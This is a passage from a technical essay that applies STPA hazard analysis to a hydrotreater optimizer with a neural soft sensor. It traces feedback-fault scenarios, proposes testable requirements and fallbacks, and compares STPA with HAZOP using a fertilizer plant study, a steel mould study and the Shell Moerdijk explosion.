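Every sensor worked as specified, and the engineers knew that the legs' movement produced a brief false signal. The case fits Thomas's class of unsafe feedback at 1,500 metres, where the feedback falsely showed a landing, and his class of unsafe controller behaviour at 40 metres, where the feedback correctly showed no landing but the software relied on a stored value. Thomas works through both versions. Filtering out brief signals or adding the radar altimeter as a second source could address the unsafe feedback. The unsafe controller behaviour could be addressed by a rule that the software must never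 cut the engines without a live landing signal, which the real software lacked.

The designers had required the computer not to use the sensor data until late in the descent. But they wrote the requirement without mentioning the false signals it was meant to guard against, and someone left it out when copying the system requirements into the software requirements. Testers simulated a sensor stuck at "touchdown" but never a brief false signal. The software handled the stuck sensor correctly, which gave the engineers some confidence. A test of the legs with the real software might have revealed the problem, but the sensors were miswired, and nobody repeated the test after fixing the wiring. Engineers make a similar mistake if they test a plant's optimizer with a broken thermocouple wire but never with a signal that goes wrong and recovers.

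Thomas attributes the oversight to a safety assessment that considered only component failures. JPL's account is slightly different. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts did list a premature touchdown signal in a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could lead to an accident. The manufacturer's description of the software and its tests left them with no concerns, and nobody traced the signal through the software's logic.

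### The hydrotreater's control structure

It would be easy to draw the soft sensor as an arrow from the reactor to the optimizer, like a thermocouple. The diagram would then have no place for its training data or its laboratory corrections. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, offer a better pattern. They study software that changes its own behaviour while it runs, and they draw its stored models as a separate element that several other components use. In the hydrotreater, the soft sensor gets its own place in the structure, and so does the bias update that alters it:

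| Element | Receives | Stores | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Bed temperature, sulfur estimate | Trained network, recent values | Inlet setpoint to the MPC |
| MPC | Optimizer's setpoint, bed temperature | Predictive model, bed limit | Inlet setpoint to the DCS |
| DCS inlet loop | MPC's setpoint, inlet temperature | Tuning | Position of the fuel valve |
| Soft sensor | Bed temperature, correction | Weights fitted to old records | Sulfur estimate to the optimizer |
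| Bias update | Laboratory result, sampling time | Past estimates | Correction to the soft sensor |
| SIS | Its own bed thermocouple | Trip temperature | Shutdown |

One bed thermocouple supplies the optimizer, the MPC and the soft sensor, and its readings also affect the bias update through past estimates. Only the SIS has a separate thermocouple. The table also lists no quality status for any value, and only the laboratory result has a timestamp. If the real design matches the table, the analysts have found a gap before writing any scenarios.

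Diemert and Weber classify such changes by how much designers can establish beforehand. Some systems choose only among settings that are safe in all conditions, while others can make changes that nobody can assess until the system is running. A bias update without limits is closer to the second case. If engineers cap each correction at 1 ppm, they can at least calculate in advance how far a false correction could move the plant, which would be 2 °C in the example that follows.

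### Tracing the move

The trace uses the hydrotreater's original numbers. The bed limit is 385 °C, the SIS trips at 410 °C, and the optimizer's target is 8 ppm of sulfur. Each extra degree lowers sulfur by 0.5 ppm, and with ordinary feed the diesel meets the target at a bed temperature of 370 °C. A difficult feed adds 6.5 ppm at every temperature, so the bed must run 13 °C hotter, at 383 °C, with the inlet at 353 °C. The soft sensor has been corrected with laboratory results and now includes the missing 6.5 ppm. The diesel is on target, but the bed is only 2 °C below its limit. If the feed gets any worse, the safe response is to reduce the feed rate.

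An earlier version of Thomas's slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), pairs each flaw in a controller's picture of the plant with a flaw in the feedback. The pairs give the analyst a list of places to look:

| The optimizer's picture | The feedback | Example in the hydrotreater |
|---|---|---|
| Is not updated | Does not arrive | The laboratory is closed |
| Is updated incorrectly | Is wrong | The thermocouple reads low |
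| Is updated too late | Is delayed | The 08:00 result arrives at 10:00 |
| Keeps an old value too long | Continues after it should have stopped | A held reading outlasts a lost connection |

A thermocouple reads 5 °C low, so the display shows 378 °C when the bed is at 383 °C, and the optimizer appears to have 7 °C to spare. The bias update has already corrected the sulfur estimate for this error. When the laboratory reports that the feed has worsened by 2 ppm, the optimizer raises the inlet temperature by 4 °C. The bed reaches 387 °C, 2 °C above the limit, while the display shows 382 °C.

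The obvious cause is a thermocouple that has drifted after years of heat. Thomas also asks about causes that involve no failure. Here, the thermocouple could be correctly reading 378 °C at its tip while the hottest part of the bed is somewhere else, perhaps because the liquid flows unevenly through the catalyst. Calibration would then find nothing wrong with the thermocouple, and the remedy would be to measure at more points.

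The connection to the thermocouple fails while the bed is at 378 °C and still warming. The DCS keeps the last reading and marks its status as bad. A program between the DCS and the optimizer drops the status, and the optimizer's software treats a value without a status as good. At 378 °C the corrected sulfur estimate is 10.5 ppm, so the optimizer raises the setpoint by another 5 °C. By then the bed has reached 383 °C, and the move sends it toward 388 °C. An optimizer that works in increments would keep raising the setpoint from there.

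No single component has to malfunction after the connection fails. Each program may follow its own documentation, and the flaw lies in how two programs interpret a missing status. If the MPC reads the signal directly from the DCS, it receives the bad status and may make the problem worse by dropping the bed temperature, and with it the temperature limit, from its calculation. The operator's screen probably shows the bad status too, so for a while the operator and the optimizer have different information about the reactor.

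The soft sensor is a neural network trained on old records that contain no bed temperatures above 378 °C, and its output levels off there. As the bed warms from 378 to 383 °C, the true sulfur content falls from 10.5 to 8 ppm, but the estimate stays at 10.5. An optimizer that works in increments then raises the setpoint again, although the diesel is already on target.

The thermocouple is accurate in this scenario, so the MPC's limit should hold the bed at 385 °C. The result is wasted fuel and a lost margin. If the thermocouple also reads 5 °C low, the same limit lets the bed reach 390 °C. Neither fault looks very alarming when the causes are listed separately.

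**An old or misaligned laboratory result.** At 08:00, with the bed at 379 °C, an operator draws a sample that contains 10 ppm. When the result arrives at 10:00, the bed is at 383 °C and the diesel is at 8 ppm. Software that compares the result with the current estimate wrongly raises the estimate by 2 ppm, even though all the measurements are accurate. The optimizer then raises the temperature setpoint by 4 °C, which would take the bed to 387 °C. Here too, the MPC's limit helps only if the bed thermocouple is right.

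A result matched to the right time can still be too old. If the ordinary feed returns at 11:00, the diesel at 383 °C contains only 1.5 ppm, but the soft sensor has no input for the feed and keeps its correction until the next result arrives at 18:00. The bed therefore stays 13 °C hotter than it needs to be for seven hours. In STPA this is a different unsafe control action, because the optimizer *fails to lower* the setpoint when the bed is near its limit, and analysts who ask only about moves the optimizer makes would miss it.

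For each scenario, Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an adversary could inject, falsify or block the information. Someone with access to the gateway could send a steady 378 °C with a good status and a fresh timestamp. Validation checks rely on the fact that accidental faults seldom agree with each other, but an intruder can change the temperature and the sulfur estimate together so that they match. At least one check therefore has to use a measurement that doesn't pass through the same network.

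### A bad status that the optimizer ignores

In the last scenario, the feedback works. The thermocouple's wire breaks, the transmitter reports the break, and the bad status reaches the optimizer, which raises the setpoint anyway.

This is unsafe controller behaviour, so the analyst looks inside the controller. Thomas suggests examining its responsibilities, decision rules, process model and operating modes, the way it interprets inputs, and any conflicting inputs. One answer from a real project was that a controller makes an assumption when feedback is unavailable. Suppose the optimizer's software replaces a bad value with the training-data average, 370 °C, and passes that to the soft sensor as well. The estimate becomes 8 + 6.5 = 14.5 ppm, and the optimizer requests a 13 °C increase. If nothing stops it, the bed goes from 383 to 396 °C, well above its limit but still below the SIS trip.

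The replacement rule is ordinary code that an engineer can read, but a trained network is harder to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out that the reasons for a learned controller's actions are spread across the whole network, and that analyzing every combination of state and action quickly becomes impossible. They therefore break the controller's task into phases and test each one separately. Their example is a delivery drone, with phases such as avoiding an obstacle and landing. They add noise to its sensors, block up to half of its field of view, delay its inputs by up to five frames, and look for conditions associated with unsafe behaviour. They use the results to set the drone's operating limits and guide its retraining.

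An optimizer could go through similar tests with the bed near its limit, during a change of feed and with fresh catalyst. The published list of sensor faults lacks constant bias and held values, which would need to be added. The paper also uses experiments to find scenarios, where ordinary STPA uses the control structure. Doing this for feedback faults would lose much of the information about their causes. An experiment might show that the optimizer overheats the bed after a lost connection, but someone would still have to find the program that dropped the status.

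Retraining can help an optimizer that ignores a bad status. But in most of the trace, more heat is the right decision given the numbers the optimizer receives, so retraining would help very little.

### Requirements that engineers can test

Thomas recommends looking for broad solutions before refining the scenarios any further, because one change to the structure may deal with several of them. The solution then has to become a requirement with a condition and a response. "The optimizer shall use reliable data" gives a tester nothing to do. These requirements for the hydrotreater, with invented limits, are more useful:

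| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Every value reaches the optimizer with its status and time of measurement. A missing status counts as bad. The optimizer makes no upward move while the bed temperature is bad or more than 10 minutes old. | Remove the status at the gateway, then disconnect the signal |
| After a 2 °C rise at the inlet, the optimizer waits until the bed reading has responded. It adds at most 4 °C before a laboratory result confirms the effect. | Freeze the bed reading and set the sulfur estimate to 14 ppm |
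| A separate check blocks upward moves when the bed reaches 382 °C. Its thermocouple supplies neither the optimizer nor the soft sensor. | Make the optimizer's thermocouple read 5 °C low |
| If the bed temperature stays bad for 15 minutes, or the newest laboratory sample is more than 18 hours old, the optimizer hands over to a defined fallback and sounds an alarm. | Trigger the handover with ordinary feed, with difficult feed and with fresh catalyst |

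Checks on status and age catch the held value, but not a transmitter that has frozen internally and still produces fresh timestamps. The wait for a response catches the frozen transmitter, because its reading doesn't rise after the inlet temperature does. It doesn't catch the thermocouple that reads 5 °C low, because that reading rises by the correct amount from the wrong starting point. The 4 °C allowance doesn't catch it either, since a single move of 4 °C was enough to take the bed to 387 °C. Only the separate thermocouple prevents that move. If its own reading is right, it also blocks the unsafe increases in the other scenarios, but it can't make the optimizer lower the setpoint after the ordinary feed returns, which still requires a new laboratory result.

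The soft sensor and the laboratory each need a requirement. The optimizer must not add heat based on an estimate whose inputs lie outside the training records. A tester can check this by setting the bed reading to 383 °C. The bias update must compare each laboratory result with the estimate for the time the sample was taken. An engineer can test this by replaying the morning described above and confirming that the correction doesn't change when the 10 ppm result arrives.

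The rule against upward moves on bad data should be outside the network, in simple code that retraining cannot alter. The tests should also run through the real gateway and software, since the status may be lost in either.

With Mars Polar Lander in mind, the engineer can also send a false bed temperature for a single cycle, restore the correct reading, and check what the optimizer does next. A running average or a stored "last good value" could retain the false reading after every signal has returned to normal.

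### Hazards that the requirements create

Each requirement changes the control structure, so the analysts have to repeat the last two steps of STPA on the new design. This is tedious, but it may reveal that a safeguard that seemed sensible is dangerous.

Many gateways leave out the status whenever it is good, so a rule that counts a missing status as bad would stop the optimizer on its first day. The engineers would then be tempted to switch the rule off. They have to configure the gateway to send every status before they enable the rule.

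The limit on unconfirmed moves can prevent a move that the plant needs. When the difficult feed arrives, the bed temperature has to rise by 13 °C, which takes four steps of at most 4 °C with three confirmations between them. On the normal laboratory schedule, the diesel stays above its sulfur limit for about a day. Even if the operators draw an extra sample after each step, the steps take at least 6 hours. The operators could instead reduce the feed rate, send the diesel to a separate tank, or raise the temperature themselves. The requirement should state which of these they may do, because an operator who has to improvise may bypass the limit.

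A separate thermocouple can drift too, and if it reads high, the check blocks heat that the plant needs. Using the SIS thermocouple for the check might save money, but then a single low reading would disable both the check and the trip. Unless the documentation explains why the separate thermocouple has to stay out of the soft sensor, someone looking for better inputs may add it in a few years, and the check would lose its independence.

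The fallback needs the most care. Thomas's examples from real projects include a controller whose design triggers the unsafe command *during* a fallback. For the hydrotreater, none of the obvious choices is safe in every situation:

- Holding the last setpoint keeps the bed at 383 °C. If the next feed releases enough extra heat to warm the bed by 5 °C, it goes to 388 °C with no optimizer to respond.
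- Returning the inlet to its usual 340 °C cools the bed to 370 °C, where the difficult feed leaves 14.5 ppm of sulfur in the diesel.
- A fixed setpoint of 350 °C may suit an old catalyst that warms the diesel by 30 °C. If nobody changes it after the catalyst is replaced, and the fresh catalyst warms the diesel by 37 °C, the bed reaches 387 °C.
- Holding the bed temperature constant works when the sulfur measurement is lost, and the US refinery described earlier does this when its analyzer is out of service. It is useless when the lost signal is the bed temperature.

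A fallback that lowers the reactor's inlet temperature setpoint should do so gradually. In a packed bed, a sudden drop in inlet temperature can briefly make the lower part hotter, because the cooler top of the bed converts less of the feed and the unreacted remainder meets catalyst that is still hot. Engineers call this wrong-way behaviour.

A better design has a different fallback for each lost signal. If recent sulfur information is missing, the controls can hold the bed temperature and increase the back-off. If the bed temperature signal is lost, they can lower the inlet temperature slowly, reduce the feed rate and call the operator. The fallback controller must not use the signal whose loss triggered it. This is easy to overlook when the MPC takes over, because it may read the same thermocouple.

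Frequent handovers are also hazardous. If the optimizer has 40 inputs, each goes bad once a month, and any of them triggers a handover, the operators take over about 1.3 times a day. They may stop investigating the reasons, or assume that the optimizer is still adjusting the inlet when it has just stopped. If only the bed temperature and the sulfur estimate trigger a handover, they take over about twice a month. The other inputs can trigger milder responses, such as a temporary ban on upward moves.

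A signal that alternates between good and bad could also switch the optimizer on and off every few minutes. Requiring an hour of good readings before the optimizer restarts would prevent this, and so would leaving the decision to a person, as the BCOOLER trials did. Before handing control back, that person needs to see why the optimizer stopped and how far the inlet setpoint has moved since. Otherwise the optimizer may restart with stored values that no longer match the system's state.

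## Whether hazard analyses find feedback flaws: comparative trials and an accident

The hydrotreater's flaws are invented, so tracing them shows how STPA works but not whether a team would find unknown flaws in a real plant. The best evidence on that comes from comparing STPA with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the method most of the process industry already uses.

### How HAZOP works

According to the consultancy Primatech, a HAZOP team divides the plant into sections called nodes, such as a pipe or a vessel. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For each combination, the team brainstorms possible causes, works out the consequences and notes the existing safeguards. The hydrotreater's HAZOP might include these entries:

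| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| More temperature in the bed | The furnace's fuel valve sticks open | The bed exceeds its limit |
| Less flow through the furnace | The feed pump slows down | The diesel overheats in the tubes |
| No hydrogen flow | The compressor stops | Carbon deposits form on the catalyst |

HAZOP can find feedback flaws. For example, a thermocouple that reads low is another possible cause of "more temperature", because it makes the controls overheat the bed. An experienced instrument engineer would probably mention it and ask whether the high-temperature alarm uses the same thermocouple.

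The gateway that drops a bad status is harder to find because it is neither a pipe nor a vessel. To find it, the HAZOP team would have to ask why the optimizer might overheat the bed, then why its input might be wrong, and then what happens to a status as it passes through the software. HAZOP lets the team decide how far back to trace a cause. STPA analysts draw the feedback path before they look for causes, so they are more likely to notice the gateway, provided they include it in the diagram.

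HAZOP teams also tend to set aside "double jeopardy", meaning two independent faults at once. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) has published an account of an oil tank explosion at an ammonia plant, where a missing pressure-switch trip and a leaking end lid both contributed. According to the account, a HAZOP would be very unlikely to identify this scenario.

Ignoring double faults is sensible when faults are brief. Two faults that each occur once a year and last 4 hours overlap about once in 1,100 years. But slow drift can last for years. Suppose a thermocouple drifts out of tolerance once in 10 years on average, and only a calibration every three years reveals it. The thermocouple is then out of tolerance about 14% of the time, and a second fault that occurs once a year will coincide with the drift about once every seven years.

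### A fertilizer plant

Leveson describes Jamal and colleagues' (2022) comparison of the two methods as the most scientific and useful so far. It concerns a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analyzed the system before it began operating, and independent reviewers had checked the results for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire.

A second team then applied STPA to the same system. It knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the system started up. Its members were experts in STPA. They knew the system less well than the HAZOP team did, but could ask specific questions about it. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time.

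The HAZOP team produced 436 actions, many of them about interlocks, alarms and procedures. But it missed the need to close a seal gas supply valve when the methanator, a reactor in the same plant, tripped. That omission contributed to the fire. According to Leveson, the STPA team's recommendations would have prevented the fire.

Leveson lists 11 kinds of problem that the HAZOP did not adequately consider. One is a lack of feedback that controllers need to make safe decisions. Another is a common cause that defeats supposedly independent safeguards. A thermocouple that feeds both the sulfur estimate and the limit check would be an example. Most of the others concern the logic of the automation, conflicts between controllers, and human procedures and assumptions.

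However, the flaw behind the fire was a missing command to a valve. Leveson doesn't give an example of missing feedback from the plant or say how many such cases there were, so the comparison is only indirect evidence that STPA finds measurement flaws.

The choice of plant also favours STPA. Both teams worked without knowing about the fire, but the researchers chose a system where HAZOP had already missed something. Suppose each method finds 80% of serious flaws and misses the rest at random. STPA would then find 80% of the flaws that HAZOP missed, so a single success for STPA would be likely even if the two methods were equally good. A second HAZOP team, also unaware of the fire, would have helped to show whether STPA's success came from the method or just from a fresh group of people.

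Leveson also developed STPA, and John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, appears to be one of the comparison's authors. These connections don't make the result wrong, and the smaller team and shorter time count in STPA's favour. But the comparison covers only one plant and one known flaw. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist and that many have the opposite bias, with HAZOP experts competing against STPA beginners.

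### Molten steel in a mould

Larit, Zennir and Rodriguez (2025), in *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, applied STPA to a steel plant in Algeria. Molten steel pours into a mould, where its outer layer solidifies, and driven rolls pull the steel out at the bottom. A radioactive detector measures the level in the mould, and an ordinary control loop adjusts the speed of the rolls to keep that level steady. If the level rises too high, molten steel can overflow. At this plant the steel falls freely into the mould, which makes the surface unsteady and the level harder to control.

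The analysis identified 16 unsafe control actions and 33 loss scenarios. Twelve of these scenarios involve the level sensor or its connection to the controller. In eight of them the measurement is wrong, and in the other four it arrives late. For example, the detector shows an acceptable level while the mould is too full, so the controller doesn't correct the level.

STPA clearly directed the analysts' attention to feedback, but most of these scenarios give only "incorrect sensor feedback" or "sensor malfunction" as the cause. None describes how a radioactive detector could show a normal level in an overfull mould. These scenarios are incomplete by the standard of Leveson and Thomas's handbook.

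Larit and colleagues argue that traditional methods may miss the combined effect of a slightly slow actuator and a slightly drifting sensor. This is a good reason to try STPA, but none of their 33 scenarios combines the two faults. They also didn't run a traditional analysis of the same system, so we can't tell from their study which method would have found more.

The proposed remedies are fairly general, such as faster sensors and regular calibration, and some don't fit the scenarios they are meant to address. In the table of requirements, the remedy for a miscalibrated sensor is faster controller hardware, and the remedy for a false high-level reading that triggers an emergency closure is operator training. The table also refers to a 34th scenario, which doesn't exist, so the numbering probably shifted. An engineer who followed the table without rereading the scenarios could fix the wrong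 part of the system.

Larit and colleagues state that they haven't tested the remedies in simulation or experiments. Their study is therefore evidence that an STPA team will write down measurement and delay faults, but not that those faults occur at the plant or that the remedies would work.

### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

An accident can show that missing feedback matters, but it is weaker evidence about which method would have found the gap. In June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, and injured two people. Like the hydrotreater, the reactor had liquid trickling down through a bed of catalyst. Operators were restarting the unit after replacing the catalyst and were heating it with warm ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid.

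The official investigation, the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), found that too little nitrogen and an unsteady flow of ethylbenzene had left parts of the catalyst dry. Ethylbenzene absorbed in the dry catalyst reacted with it, and no liquid was flowing there to carry the heat away. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the resulting hot spots, which grew until the reaction ran out of control. The pressure rose from about 7 bar to the bursting point within two minutes.

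Operators also lacked a direct measurement of how fast the unit was warming; Leveson points out in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* that the screens showed just the temperatures themselves. The design specified a rate of 30 °C per hour, but the work instructions left this out, and the staff agreed on 50. The operator thought the unit was heating too slowly and added more heat. The first reactor went from 20 to 130 °C in two hours, an average of 55 °C per hour.

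These gaps can exist even when every sensor works. An accurate thermometer can miss a hotter spot elsewhere in the bed, as in the hydrotreater. Quality flags don't reveal such a gap because a missing measurement has no signal to check.

More feedback might not have been enough, though. The pressure difference across the second reactor's catalyst is normally 20 to 50 millibars, but that evening it fluctuated between 100 and 200 for more than an hour and a half. The operators had this warning but didn't stop. They expected unstable readings during a restart, and everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

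This belief came from a 1977 test with an earlier catalyst. The manufacturer had since increased the catalyst's content of reactive chromium compounds from 0.1–0.2% to as much as 5%, but Shell didn't repeat the test.

The explosion is weak evidence about whether HAZOP would have failed, because Shell had chosen another method for this unit, a Desk Safety Review. The review covered normal production and the chemical preparation of the catalyst but left out the warm-up. Shell's engineers already knew that dry catalyst could lead to hot spots and a runaway reaction in the two phases it covered. A HAZOP that included the warm-up might have identified the same danger under "less flow" or "more temperature".

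An STPA team could have asked why an operator might add heat when part of the bed was already too hot. That question leads to the missing sensors and rate display, even if nobody knows what would cause the hot spot. But a team that considered the warm-up harmless might have skipped it, as the Desk Safety Review did. Leveson wrote the analysis after the accident, using the official report, so it can't show that a team would have asked that question in advance.

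### The case for using both

Baybutt and Agraz-Boeneker (2008), in *A Comparison of the Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Study with Major Hazard Analysis (MHA)*, call HAZOP more thorough and complete than other classical methods, even though they promote a rival to it. Their main criticism is that it is tedious and slow, which can reduce the quality of the work. Going through the plant one pipe and vessel at a time also brings in people who know what each pump, valve and chemical can do. An STPA team with an excellent control diagram but little knowledge of catalysts might not realize that a new feed releases more heat.

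HAZOP's weakness with software may also come partly from how teams usually apply it. The method allows a team to treat the sulfur estimate as a quantity and ask about "no estimate", "less than the true sulfur" or "later than the sample". A team that did this for every input to the optimizer would probably find many of the same flaws as STPA. The team would still need to trace how those flaws interact, which is easier with STPA's control structure.

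The HAZOP and STPA teams can use each other's results. A HAZOP of the hydrotreater identifies dangerous states, such as a bed near its limit with a difficult feed, and the STPA team can use those states as the contexts for unsafe setpoint moves. If the STPA team then finds that the alarm and the optimizer share a thermocouple, the HAZOP team can stop counting that alarm as an independent safeguard. Most plants already have a HAZOP, so adding an STPA of the optimizer and its feedback would take a moderate amount of work.

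If each method independently missed 20% of serious flaws, both would miss the same flaw 4% of the time. The real benefit of using both is likely to be smaller because the teams share drawings, colleagues and beliefs. At Moerdijk, a second team that also believed ethylbenzene was harmless could easily have repeated the first team's mistake.

Neither the fertilizer-plant comparison nor the mould study tested STPA on a learned optimizer that relies on soft sensors. Diemert and Weber applied it to software that changes its own behaviour, and Senczyszyn and colleagues applied it to a learned controller for a delivery drone. It is reasonable to expect STPA to help with the hydrotreater because it examines how feedback can mislead a controller. However, these studies don't show how many of an optimizer's measurement flaws a team would find.

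A list of scenarios also gives no probabilities. Larit and colleagues ranked their unsafe control actions by multiplying scores for probability and severity, but they based those scores on the plant's existing risk assessment. Leveson defines risk by how well a system's controls enforce its safety limits, and rejects the usual definition of probability combined with severity. Her definition works fairly well for software flaws. If a gateway drops the bad status every time a connection fails, engineers should fix it without first estimating a probability. The definition helps less when a plant has to choose between a second thermocouple and more frequent laboratory samples, because that choice depends on how often thermocouples drift and feeds change.

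Leveson also suggests that the plant monitor the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and treat any that no longer hold as a warning sign. At Moerdijk, this would have meant checking whether the catalyst's composition had changed. At the hydrotreater, engineers could check after every software update that the separate bed thermocouple still doesn't feed the soft sensor, and repeat that part of the analysis if it does.
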